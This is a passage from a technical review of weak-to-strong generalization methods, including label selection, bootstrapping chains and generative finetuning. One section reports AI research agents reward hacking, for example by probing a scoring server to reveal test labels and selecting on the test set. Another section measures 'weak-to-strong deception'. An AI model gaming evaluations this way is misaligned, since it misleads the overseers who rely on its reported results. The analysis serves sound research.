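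The selective method outperformed the baselines in every comparison, but the comparison was uneven. Lang and colleagues built on OpenAI's released code with its default settings, which for the confidence loss would include the abrupt jump in the warm-up. They do not describe tuning the baselines or report how much results varied between runs.

The true labels from ARC matter more. In one variant, the student learned to predict P(IK) from ARC but still trained on every weak label, unchanged. With the Qwen supervisor, this alone raised the SciQ score from 88.10% to 89.98%, three quarters of the full method's gain. It produced two thirds of the gain on BoolQ and about a third on CosmosQA. The variant matched or beat the confidence loss on all three datasets.

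The estimate of P(IK) is also unreliable on hard questions. After training on ARC, it separated known from unknown SciQ questions with a ROC AUC of 0.89. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, its ROC AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents, and several of the methods the agents found also select, reweight or correct weak labels. The agents started from different broad suggestions and shared findings and code. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the earlier methods that two researchers had tuned.

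Neither number measures how well the confidence loss works. The human-tuned methods were training on all weak labels, training only on confident weak labels, drawing labels from the strong model without supervision, and training the strong model to write critiques for the weak one. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a third-party summary of the published code, lists five baselines, none with a name that suggests a confidence loss. A baseline may still use one without being named for it, so a direct comparison would require checking the code.

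One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust the supervisor on each example.

1. Prompt the strong model, before any finetuning, to choose between the two replies. Repeat this with several prompt wordings and with the replies in both orders. The average preference is a first guess at the true answer.
2. For each example, record how confident the supervisor is, how strongly the strong model leans, how much that leaning varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
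3. Fit a model of the supervisor's errors that predicts from these features how often it picks reply A when A is better and how often it picks A when B is better. The true answers are unknown, so the fit looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Combine the first guess and the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a new soft label.
5. Finetune the student on the new labels. Then use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

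Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such examples, the new probability for A is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21.$$

At 70% reliability it is 0.5, and at 55% it is 0.66, so an unreliable supervisor barely changes the strong model's prediction. This works only if that prediction is informative. Without true labels, the method can estimate the supervisor's reliability only from the disagreement between the two models, so poor initial predictions from the strong model will make a good supervisor look unreliable.

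The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.93. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and samples training examples more often when that direction agrees with the weak label. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies, and averages 16 such students.

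### Transfer and reward hacking

The agents' methods varied in how well they worked outside the chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of them on mathematics and coding, where the researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the method. The most effective had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, where the strong model's untrained judgements were much weaker.

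Wen and colleagues then applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the first step, where the base model's preferences between the production replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that better prompting would have brought out stronger preferences, since they had only read the probabilities of a single token, "A" or "B", and had not let the model reason before choosing. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the detailed account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97.

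The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, a behaviour known as reward hacking. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often.

Other tricks exploited the scoring system, which held the true labels on a separate server and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. An agent could change its answer to a single test question, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. One agent trained many students with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test set and used it to train the next generation.

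Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. But the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably too high even if no hacks contributed to it. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks reappeared.

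## How to bootstrap through intermediate model sizes

Bootstrapping keeps the ordinary loss and replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several smaller ones. It should help wherever weak supervision fails because the gap between supervisor and student is large.

Bootstrapping comes from older proposals for controlling very capable AI systems. Burns and colleagues cite Christiano (2018), Worley (2021) and Leike and Sutskever (2023), among others, for the suggestion that people could align a system only slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to align a smarter one. A chain of language models tests that plan on a small scale.

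### The procedure

1. Put the pretrained models in order of size, $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_n$, and set aside a separate batch of unlabelled examples for each training step.
2. Finetune $M_1$ on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and no other model in the chain sees a true label.
3. Label the first batch with $M_1$ and finetune $M_2$ on those labels.
4. Label the second batch with the finetuned $M_2$ and finetune $M_3$ on those labels. Continue in the same way up to $M_n$, the strong student.
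5. Finetune another copy of $M_n$ directly on labels from $M_1$, for comparison.
6. Calculate the PGR of both students from the score of $M_1$ and the ceiling of $M_n$. The intermediate students' scores don't enter into it.

For chess, OpenAI used two intermediate sizes, so each chain had three training steps. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, with five passes over the data in batches of 32 and no early stopping.

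The fresh examples matter because a model partly memorizes the labels it trains on. If $M_2$ relabelled the puzzles it had just trained on, it would repeat many of $M_1$'s mistakes, and $M_3$ would learn from much the same labels as if the chain had skipped $M_2$. On new puzzles, $M_2$ has to rely on what it has learned about chess.

When data are scarce, a chain can alternate between two batches instead of using a third. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 4,000 examples in each batch. The weak supervisor trained on the first batch and labelled the second. The intermediate model then trained on the second and labelled the first, which it had never seen. These last labels may contain a little information about the true answers, because the weak supervisor had trained on them.

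OpenAI's comparison slightly favours the chain, which used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles in total, while the direct step used only 50,000. The final student trained on 50,000 puzzles in both cases. A stricter test would train the direct student on all 150,000. The extra labels might not help it much, since they come from the same weak supervisor and also give it more chances to learn that supervisor's errors.

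### What the chain did for chess

Bootstrapping raised PGR on the chess puzzles, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with direct training it levelled off as the size gap between student and supervisor grew.

This is consistent with the naive finetuning results on chess, where PGR was much higher when the gap between supervisor and student was small. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements in preliminary experiments on the language datasets, and none in reward modelling.

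Chess has a further baseline because a base model can attempt the puzzles without finetuning. OpenAI wrote the puzzles in the same format as the game records in the models' pretraining data. Those games came from players rated at least 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player. Without finetuning, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Some strong students with much weaker supervisors scored below the untrained strong model. A bootstrapping chain therefore has to beat that model as well as the student trained directly on the weak supervisor's labels, and this gets harder as the student grows.

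### A worked chain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weak supervisor scores 30 and the next three models have ceilings of 45, 60 and 75. If each model recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling, the scores along the chain are as follows.

| Step | Supervisor's score | Student's ceiling | Gap | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1 \to M_2$ | 30 | 45 | 15 | 36 |
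| $M_2 \to M_3$ | 36 | 60 | 24 | 45.6 |
| $M_3 \to M_4$ | 45.6 | 75 | 29.4 | 57.4 |

The gaps grow along the chain even though the ceilings are evenly spaced, because each student falls short of its ceiling and then becomes the next supervisor.

Whether 57.4 is a good result depends on what a direct step from 30 to 75 would have achieved.

| PGR of each small step | PGR of the direct step | Chain reaches | Direct step reaches |
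|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 34.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 57.4 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.4 | 34.5 |

The first row resembles chess, where large gaps between teacher and student lowered PGR. The second resembles the language datasets, where PGR rose with the size of the student, so a small step between small models recovered a smaller share of the gap than a big step to a large model.

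In the last two rows the PGR is the same for small and large gaps, and the chain still wins. A student that recovers a share $g$ of the gap ends up at

$$(1-g)\times\text{supervisor's score} + g\times\text{its own ceiling}.$$

The final student's ceiling is fixed, so any improvement in its supervisor raises its score. The chain of intermediate models raises the score by providing a better supervisor.

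In this example, using only the larger intermediate model, which has a ceiling of 60, gives most of the benefit of the full chain. With a PGR of 0.4 at every step, this shorter chain reaches 55.2, compared with 57.4 for the full chain and 48 for the direct step. A chain with only the smaller intermediate model reaches 51.6.

### Why reward modelling did not benefit

Burns and colleagues attribute the weak results outside chess to naive PGR rising or staying roughly constant as the gap widened on the language datasets and in reward modelling. A rising PGR is enough to explain those results, but the worked example shows that a constant one is not. At a PGR of about 0.1, which was typical in reward modelling, a chain of three equal steps should raise the overall PGR to 0.19, nearly double the direct result.

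The calculation must therefore be wrong somewhere, most likely in assuming that every step recovers the same share. OpenAI measured naive PGR with supervisors trained on true labels, but in a chain only $M_1$ is trained that way. Every later supervisor is a weakly trained student. If the chain in the last row of the table gained nothing over the direct step, and its first step still had a PGR of 0.1, the two later steps would have a PGR of only about 0.04 each. This suggests that students recover less from an intermediate student's labels than from those of a model trained on true labels, but this is an inference from OpenAI's results that the team did not test.

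A plausible reason is that the later steps have fewer errors to filter out. A student improves on its supervisor by failing to pick up errors that are hard for it to learn. The errors that remain after the first step are the ones $M_2$ could learn, and $M_3$, a larger model with the same pretraining data, can probably learn them too. EleutherAI's relabelling experiment, in which a model trained a fresh copy of itself, is the limiting case of a chain whose models don't grow, and it gave no consistent improvement either.

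The gain could also have been too small to detect in a preliminary experiment. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 10 points below the ceiling, a rise in PGR from 0.10 to 0.19 would add only 0.9 points.

A direct test would compare two supervisors of the same size and accuracy, one trained on weak labels and the other on a smaller set of true labels. Each would label the same examples to train the next student model. If the second supervisor produced the better student model, the kind of error would matter as well as the number.

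### Chains and conflicting goals

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* examines the danger that a student might do well on questions its supervisor understands but badly on those the supervisor doesn't, where nobody would notice. Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem, which Yang and colleagues call weak-to-strong deception. They look for it when a student has to learn two conflicting goals.

The main goal in their experiments was harmlessness. The weak supervisor judged which of two replies was less harmful, and the student learned from those judgements. In the setting they used to test chains, the student also trained on 4,000 pairs that humans had labelled for helpfulness. This made the student somewhat less accurate on harmlessness, and the question was where the new mistakes occurred.

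To decide what a model knows, Yang and colleagues finetuned the weak and the strong model on true labels. A model knows an example if this version of it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. A new mistake is an example that a student trained for harmlessness alone gets right and a student trained for both goals gets wrong. The deception score is then

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{new mistakes that the strong model knows and the weak model does not}}{\text{all new mistakes}}.$$

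If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 40 of them are on examples that only the strong model can get right, the score is 0.4.

One of their examples is a prompt about stealing electricity from a utility company, with a harmless reply and a reply that lists methods. GPT-2, the weak model, gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.43, so it could not identify the right answer. Mistral-7B, the strong model, gave it 0.99 after training on true labels. When Mistral was trained under GPT-2's supervision for harmlessness alone, it gave the harmless reply 0.53, which is barely correct. Adding helpfulness as a training goal lowered the probability to 0.30, which counts as both a new mistake and deception.

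The measurement doesn't support a word as strong as "deception". The student was almost undecided before the second goal was added, presumably because GPT-2's labels are little better than guesses on prompts like this one. Any extra pressure will first change the answers the student only slightly prefers, and those preferences will be weakest where the supervisor's labels were least reliable. This can happen without the student identifying which prompts its supervisor can label correctly. The score is still a useful warning because it counts the mistakes a weak supervisor is least able to catch.

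Deception scores rose with the gap between the weak supervisor and the student, so Yang and colleagues tried bootstrapping as a remedy. They kept Mistral-7B as the final student and put one intermediate model between it and each weak supervisor, testing every available GPT-2 and OPT model that fell between the two. They introduced the conflicting goal only at the last step. Accuracy improved, and deception scores were consistently lower than with direct supervision, though the researchers describe the effect as limited.

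A strength of the comparison is that adding an intermediate model doesn't change the region that only the strong model knows, because that region depends on the original weak model and on Mistral. A lower score therefore can't come from a smaller region. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model knows some of the examples the weak one doesn't. Better labels on those examples would also give the student firmer answers there, which fits the thin-majority explanation.

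Two methods that focus on confident labels did not work as well. Training only on pairs that the weak model had labelled correctly and confidently did not lower the scores. Weighting each pair by the weak model's confidence had little effect in the reward-modelling version of the test. Afzali and colleagues later found the same kind of weighting helpful for preference training. Both methods reduce the number of bad labels, but only a chain of intermediate models can also add good labels for pairs that the weak model cannot label reliably.

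All of these results come from single runs. Students trained directly by the two smallest GPT-2 models also failed to match their own supervisors in this preference setting, so a chain could improve on them without producing a good student. The results are still more favourable to chains on preference data than OpenAI's. Jeon and colleagues tested a single intermediate model on shifted data and found that the chain helped on images but not on language.

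### A chain of closed models

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) used a small open-weight model to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to train GPT-4o mini. OpenAI keeps the parameters of both GPT models private, and outsiders can finetune them only through its paid service. OpenAI has not published their sizes, so the chain increases in ability but not necessarily in size. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base models in OpenAI's experiments.

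The task was to answer questions in the voice of a pirate without becoming less accurate. Weak models prompted to talk like pirates answered 100 training questions. They usually got the voice right and often got the facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B gave a cheerful nautical greeting and named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Talking like a pirate doesn't depend on knowing the facts, so the test separates the voice, which the student should learn, from the errors, which it should ignore.

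GPT-4o graded the students' answers to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for content and style. The table shows the published scores averaged over four weak models.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
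| Weak and strong answers mixed | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

For refined labels, the researchers put five weakly answered questions in the strong model's prompt, asked it to answer a new one, and finetuned it on its answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked up the pirate voice from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman. For the last row, they approximated the confidence loss, which the service does not allow, by training the strong model on every question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with its own. This method is too different from the real loss to count as a test of it.

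Through the chain, the strong model learned the voice well but also picked up many of the factual errors. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that this method loses somewhat less accuracy than direct training but still corrupts the strong model too much. Training on refined labels preserved far more of the accuracy, but style scores on AlpacaEval were somewhat lower. However, the chain was short, with only two steps, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had only 100 examples for learning to separate the voice from the mistakes.

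The paper's theory gives a reason to doubt that more steps would solve the problem. It treats finetuning as regression, in which the student ends up as a weighted average of its supervisor and its own untrained version. The supervisor has the right style but the wrong facts, and the reverse is true of the untrained model, so no choice of weights removes both errors.

Somerstep and colleagues don't analyse chains in this model, but it extends to them easily if all the untrained models behave the same way. Suppose each student is a mix of 80% its supervisor and 20% its untrained self. The original weak model's share is then 80% after one step, 64% after two and 51% after three. A chain is therefore equivalent to a single step with a stronger pull towards the untrained model, which dilutes both the weak model's errors and what it was meant to teach. In practice, a larger intermediate model may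 be better at separating the two, which the regression model leaves out.

Somerstep and colleagues also object to how OpenAI measured success. A student that beats its weak supervisor may still be worse than the strong model was before this training, so they argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also beats that original model. After direct training on answers from each of three weak models, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test on two sets of maths problems, often by a wide margin. OpenAI's chess students sometimes failed it too. The test is most useful for tasks like these, which a model can attempt without finetuning.

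### What refinement leaves behind

Refinement did better than the chain here, but it also has limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) compares refinement with methods that learn from the weak labels themselves, which include both direct training and bootstrapped chains. The paper models a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas. The strong model has good versions of every concept but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak model has the right proportions, though its versions of the concepts are poor.

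In this framework, neither direct training nor refinement reaches the target, however much data it has. Direct training passes on the weak model's poor versions of concepts. Refinement uses the strong model's good versions, but the strong model has to guess the intended concept from the weak examples in its prompt, and it keeps some weight on the wrong concepts. The proofs cover a single step of direct training, so they do not settle whether a chain of intermediate models could do better.

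It is possible to reach the target by identifying the concepts in each model separately, then combining the strong model's versions with the weak model's proportions. Somerstep and colleagues call this method idealised and probably impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They tried a simple form of it on the pirate task, sorting the strong model's answers into clusters, picking the cluster most similar to the weak answers, and finetuning GPT-4o mini on that cluster. The student learned the voice and kept its accuracy, whereas direct training reduced accuracy and refinement taught it only part of the voice. This works only if the strong model's answers already include a recognisable cluster in the wanted style, which they assumed from the start.

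### A longer chain with selected labels

*Trust Functions*, which trains a small network to recognise reliable weak labels, also tests a chain from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B on strategy games. The table gives scores for students at three points along the chain.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Qwen3-0.6B, all labels | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, all labels | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
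| Chain, trusted labels only | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

An ordinary chain helped by 3.1 points at 4 billion parameters, then by only 0.5 and 1.0 points, so its advantage did not build up as it does in the worked example. This would fit if models learn less from intermediate students' labels, although differences of a point or less may be noise.

Selecting labels at each step made a much larger difference, adding 6 to 9 points to the ordinary chain, with the biggest gain at the end. The paper reports that the chain with selection beat a single selected step at every size, by a growing margin. If each supervisor's remaining errors are the ones its successor can easily learn, it makes sense to remove them before training the successor, and these results support doing so.

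The final student also outscored a model trained on the same number of true labels, though, as in the paper's chess tests, this may reflect which examples the filter picked. A drawback of selection is that a trust function uses the activations of one particular supervisor, so a chain presumably needs a new trust function at every step, each trained on questions with known answers.

### When a chain is worth trying

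A pilot on a task with true labels can show whether a chain is promising by comparing the naive PGR across a small gap with the naive PGR across the full gap. The break-even points below assume three steps and evenly spaced ceilings.

| PGR of each small step | The chain wins if the direct PGR is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |

These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that intermediate students teach as well as models trained on ground-truth labels. A direct PGR far below the threshold, as on chess, is therefore a good reason to build a chain, but one just under it is not.

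Adding one intermediate model and checking its score before adding more is safer. If $M_2$ scores no higher than $M_1$, the next model gains nothing from training on $M_2$'s labels instead of $M_1$'s. On tasks that the models can attempt without finetuning, each student should also score higher after finetuning than before. If an intermediate model scores lower after finetuning, the original version would be a better supervisor.

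The extra compute depends on how closely the model sizes are spaced. Finetuning compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If every step uses the same number of examples and each model is ten times the size of the one before, two intermediate models add about 11% to the compute needed to train the final student. Intermediate models of 4 and 8 billion parameters add 86% when the final student has 14 billion. Labelling takes less compute than training, since the supervisor only has to read each example once.

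Data may be the tighter limit. A three-step chain needs three batches of examples, and splitting a fixed supply leaves each student with a third of it. The steps also must run in sequence, so a mistake in an early step, such as badly calibrated labels, means repeating every step after it.

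## How to finetune on unlabelled task data first

Generative finetuning first trains the student to predict the next token in text from the task, then trains it on the unchanged weak labels. It is the only one of OpenAI's three techniques that improved reward modelling.

Language-model training can make a concept more salient without any labels for it. Burns and colleagues cite Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a language model on online reviews without sentiment labels and found that it had learned to represent sentiment clearly. Knowing whether a reviewer likes a product helps to predict the next word. A model trained to continue both good and bad chat replies may likewise predict them better if it represents whether a reply is good or bad. The weak labels would then only have to indicate a distinction the student already makes.

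### The procedure

For reward modelling, the steps are as follows.

1. Take the comparison data and discard the preferences. List every conversation with each of its candidate replies, including the replies that people ranked worst.
2. Finetune the pretrained student on these texts with the ordinary language-modelling loss. For a conversation $d$ and a reply made up of tokens $u_1, \dots, u_T$, the loss on the reply is
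$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(u_t \mid d, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}).$$
3. Replace the output layer with one that produces a single number, the score of a reply.
4. Train this model on the weak preference labels, as in naive finetuning. OpenAI made one pass in batches of 220 comparisons, without early stopping.
5. Put another copy of the pretrained model through steps 2 and 3, then train it on the true preferences. This is the ceiling.

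Burns and colleagues don't specify how many passes to make in step 2, or whether the loss should also cover the tokens of the conversation. If each reply appears in only one comparison, a single pass roughly doubles the compute needed to train the student, because it processes each reply once with its conversation, as the preference training does.

A careless implementation can leak the preferences into step 2. If the dataset repeats preferred replies more often than rejected ones, the student will learn to assign higher probability to the preferred kind, so including each reply once is safer. Implementations that put two replies in the same text should also randomize their order, since many datasets store the preferred reply first. Leaving the test conversations out of step 2 ensures that the test measures performance on new text.

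Companies already do something similar when they train reward models, which they usually start from a model finetuned on demonstrations of good answers. OpenAI's naive students started from base models, so standard practice may already provide part of the gain. OpenAI reused its comparison data for the generative finetuning to avoid adding a new set of demonstrations.

### Why the ceiling needs the same step

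The extra training also improves reward models that learn from true labels. If only the student received it, PGR would combine the effects of a better starting model and better use of the weak labels.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisor scores 60% and the student recovers a tenth of the gap with or without the extra finetuning step.

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
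| Student | 61 | 62 |
| Ceiling | 70 | 80 |
| PGR against the matching ceiling | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PGR against the old ceiling | 0.1 | 0.2 |

PGR doubles when measured against the old ceiling, although the student still recovers the same share of what the improved model can do. If the improvement were large enough, PGR could exceed 1. OpenAI avoided this by also finetuning the ceiling model on the unlabelled task data first.

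The adjusted PGR can hide a gain that would matter to anyone who wanted to use the student, though. The student in the table is a point more accurate after the step, but its PGR is unchanged.

### What OpenAI measured

With the adjusted ceiling, generative finetuning raised PGR on the ChatGPT preference data by "approximately 10-20%". These must be percentage points, because naive finetuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. A relative increase of 10–20% would bring that to 11% or 12%, far too little to fit the team's other results.

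One of those results combines the step with stopping training when the student was most accurate on the true labels. This gave a PGR of about 30–40%, which Burns and colleagues consider competitive with naive finetuning on the language datasets and chess. But the stopping rule needs true labels, so nobody could use it in practice. Without it, the PGR is roughly 20–30%, which leaves most of the gap unrecovered.

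In the main experiment, the supervisors did not receive the extra finetuning step. This resembles the intended use, in which human raters would stay the same while their student trained on more text. It also familiarizes the student, but not its supervisor, with the replies. OpenAI therefore ran a variant in which every base model, including the supervisors, received the extra step. PGR still improved, so the gain does not depend on withholding the step from the supervisors. However, the variant changes the weak labels as well as the student, so it is a poorer measure of how the step affects the student alone.

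The results come from one proprietary dataset, and the paper shows them in plots, with approximate ranges in the text. The paper's summary chart for reward modelling uses a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, while the charts for the other two settings use GPT-4. Burns and colleagues suggest that generative finetuning could help in all three settings, but they report results only for reward modelling.

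### Who wrote the replies

Even with the preferences discarded, the replies can give the student outside help. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that people or models stronger than the student may have written some of them. By training to predict these replies, the student may learn to recognise good answers from the examples rather than from what it already knew. Burns and colleagues compare this to the leakage that occurs when pretraining text contains human solutions to a task. A superhuman model would not have examples from a more capable author to learn from.

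Including badly ranked replies protects against leaking the preference labels directly, but even a poor reply by a strong model can teach a weaker one a good deal about the subject.

OpenAI proposed collecting replies only from weaker models but left this for future work. The test would be fairly easy to run, because the initial finetuning doesn't have to use the same text that the reward model later compares. One could keep the comparison data and replace only the replies in step 2 with ones from the weak supervisor's base model. If most of the gain remained, stronger authors could not be its main source. If the gain disappeared, the technique would look more like teaching the strong model than eliciting what it already knows.

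### The linear-probe test of salience

The explanation for why generative finetuning helps relies mostly on "salience", which is hard to measure. As one possible measure, Burns and colleagues tested how well a linear probe can predict the right answer from the model's final activations. If the probe does well, a flat boundary already separates right answers from wrong ones in those activations.

They averaged the accuracy of several training methods over some of the language datasets.

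| Training of the model itself | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond pretraining | true labels | 72% |
| finetuned on weak labels | true labels | 78% |
| finetuned on true labels | none | 82% |

The pretrained model did not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way, since a linear probe trained on perfect labels was 10 points less accurate than full finetuning. Finetuning the model on weak labels before training the probe closed 60% of that gap, and the probe was then noticeably more accurate than the weakly finetuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier for a probe to find, even where the model did not give that answer. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) had similarly found that models trained on biased data gave biased outputs but kept good linear representations of the intended concept.

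The probe that reached 78% learned from true labels, so this is not a weak-to-strong result. Burns and colleagues suggest turning it into a weak-to-strong method by first finetuning on weak labels, to make the concept more linear, and then extracting the concept with a probe that needs only weak labels. EleutherAI got poor results from probes trained on weak labels, but it used the pretrained model's activations without that finetuning, so its results don't settle whether the suggestion works. EleutherAI's probes worked slightly better on middle layers than on early or late ones, so OpenAI's 72%, which comes from the final layer, may understate what the pretrained model already represented.

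A more serious limitation is that the experiment did not involve generative finetuning. It measured the effect of weak labels on language datasets, whereas the reward-model gain came from language-model training on chat replies. One could test the link between the two by training a probe on true preferences before and after the generative step and comparing its accuracy. OpenAI does not report such a test, so increased salience is a plausible but not established explanation for the gain. The step could also help by adapting a base model to the chat format.

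### What salience might mean

The explanation is circular unless salience is measured independently of the outcome. Otherwise, weak supervision elicits a concept because the concept is salient, and the concept counts as salient because weak supervision elicits it. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions. They suggest that a salient concept, besides being linearly represented, should require little change to the model.

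EleutherAI offers a Bayesian interpretation, in which a salient concept is one with a high prior probability in the student, before it is trained on any labels. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's way of labelling than for the true task, because the supervisor's way of labelling fits them exactly. The student can still learn the true task if its prior for that task is high enough. On this interpretation, generative finetuning should raise that prior.

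Finetuning on unlabelled task data is not guaranteed to strengthen the concept the student is meant to learn. Predicting replies also rewards a model for keeping track of their length, tone and probable author. If the supervisor mistakes length for quality, a student that has become more sensitive to length will copy that mistake more easily.

The same ambiguity affects overlap density, a method that AI agents found in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best match the strong model's internal representations. Its checks include whether a simple classifier can predict the label from those representations and whether similar examples have the same label. The method reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences, so this match can be a useful signal. But a systematic error that the strong model represents clearly would also pass these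 checks.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) formalises elicitation in a way that allows proofs. It treats the true reward as a sum of components, one per task, each of which depends on a single direction in the input. A small network specialises in one task and supervises a larger network that has prior knowledge. This defines "concept" precisely, but only for two-layer networks, and it does not yet provide a way to measure the salience of helpfulness in a language model.

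### Evidence from open-weight models

No one has cleanly replicated the reward-model result. A clean replication would need to train a student on weak preference labels with and without the generative step, measure a matching ceiling for each, and use models and data that others can obtain.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports the same gains as OpenAI from generative finetuning in weak-to-strong training, 10–20% from the finetuning and 30–40% when it is combined with early stopping. It also repeats OpenAI's rise from about 25% to nearly 80% for the confidence loss. These figures should not count as independent confirmation.

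- They describe using pretrained GPT-4-family models through OpenAI's paid service and replacing the output layer, which the service does not allow.
- The method section lists two settings, language tasks and chess, but the results include a third, ChatGPT reward modelling. OpenAI's data for that setting are proprietary, and the paper does not explain where its own came from.
- A table gives the PGR that remains after removing each technique. The caption names generative finetuning as one of the two most important, yet removing it leaves the highest PGR, 0.70, which would make it the least important.
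- The paper attributes the 30–40% to "early-stopping techniques" and omits that OpenAI's version relied on true labels.

Other researchers have trained weak-to-strong reward models on open data without this step. Wen and colleagues did not include it among the earlier methods they tuned by hand. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests how such models perform when the kind of preference changes, and it trains the student directly on the supervisor's labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) comes closer because it tests the effect of more language-model training, though on general text rather than text from the task. It finetunes 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and 154 of Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in pretraining, on two preference datasets.

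The closest test of this step uses true labels. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models first to write two replies to each prompt, without being told which was better, and then to choose between replies. Each stage made one pass over 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. The second stage used label smoothing, with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for the preferred reply. The fairest comparison is with a model that had the same smoothing but skipped the first stage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

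| Model and test | Preference training only | Replies first, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Unified-Feedback | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 66.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RewardBench | 79.0 | 83.6 |

These models had already learned to follow instructions, so the benefit is not limited to base models that haven't learned the chat format. For weak-to-strong training, though, the table shows only that the ceiling rises. PGR would improve only if students trained on weak labels gained proportionately more.

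In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested which text is useful. They trained models first on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, then on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| Text in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| no first stage | 56.5% |
| general replies, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| general replies, including summaries | 71.6% |
| summaries only | 74.7% |

Text from the task itself worked best, as the salience explanation predicts. But about 60% of the total gain came from text without summaries. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at reading pairs of replies, which is a more general skill than recognising a good summary.

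Outside reward modelling, researchers call this kind of step task-adaptive pretraining, and its results are mixed. *Don't Stop Pretraining?* (2023) and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) caution that training on task text alone may not be the best preparation for finetuning. They propose adding the prompt template and a label to each text, using a model's own guesses where true labels are missing. *Don't Stop Pretraining?* reports substantially larger gains from this version on tasks with one or two sentences. But in weak-to-strong training, the labels would be the supervisor's guesses, which would expose the student to the supervisor's errors before the main training began.

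A proper replication would take little compute. Wen and colleagues have released their preference data and baselines, and each of their finetuning runs takes less than two hours. The replication could compare four versions of the student: one with no first stage, and three first finetuned on the task's own replies, unrelated chat text, or replies from a model no stronger than the supervisor. Training each version once on weak labels and once on true labels makes eight runs, or 24 with three random seeds. The preference training for all 24 would take less than 48 hours on one machine, not counting the first stage.

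## Checking that a gain is real

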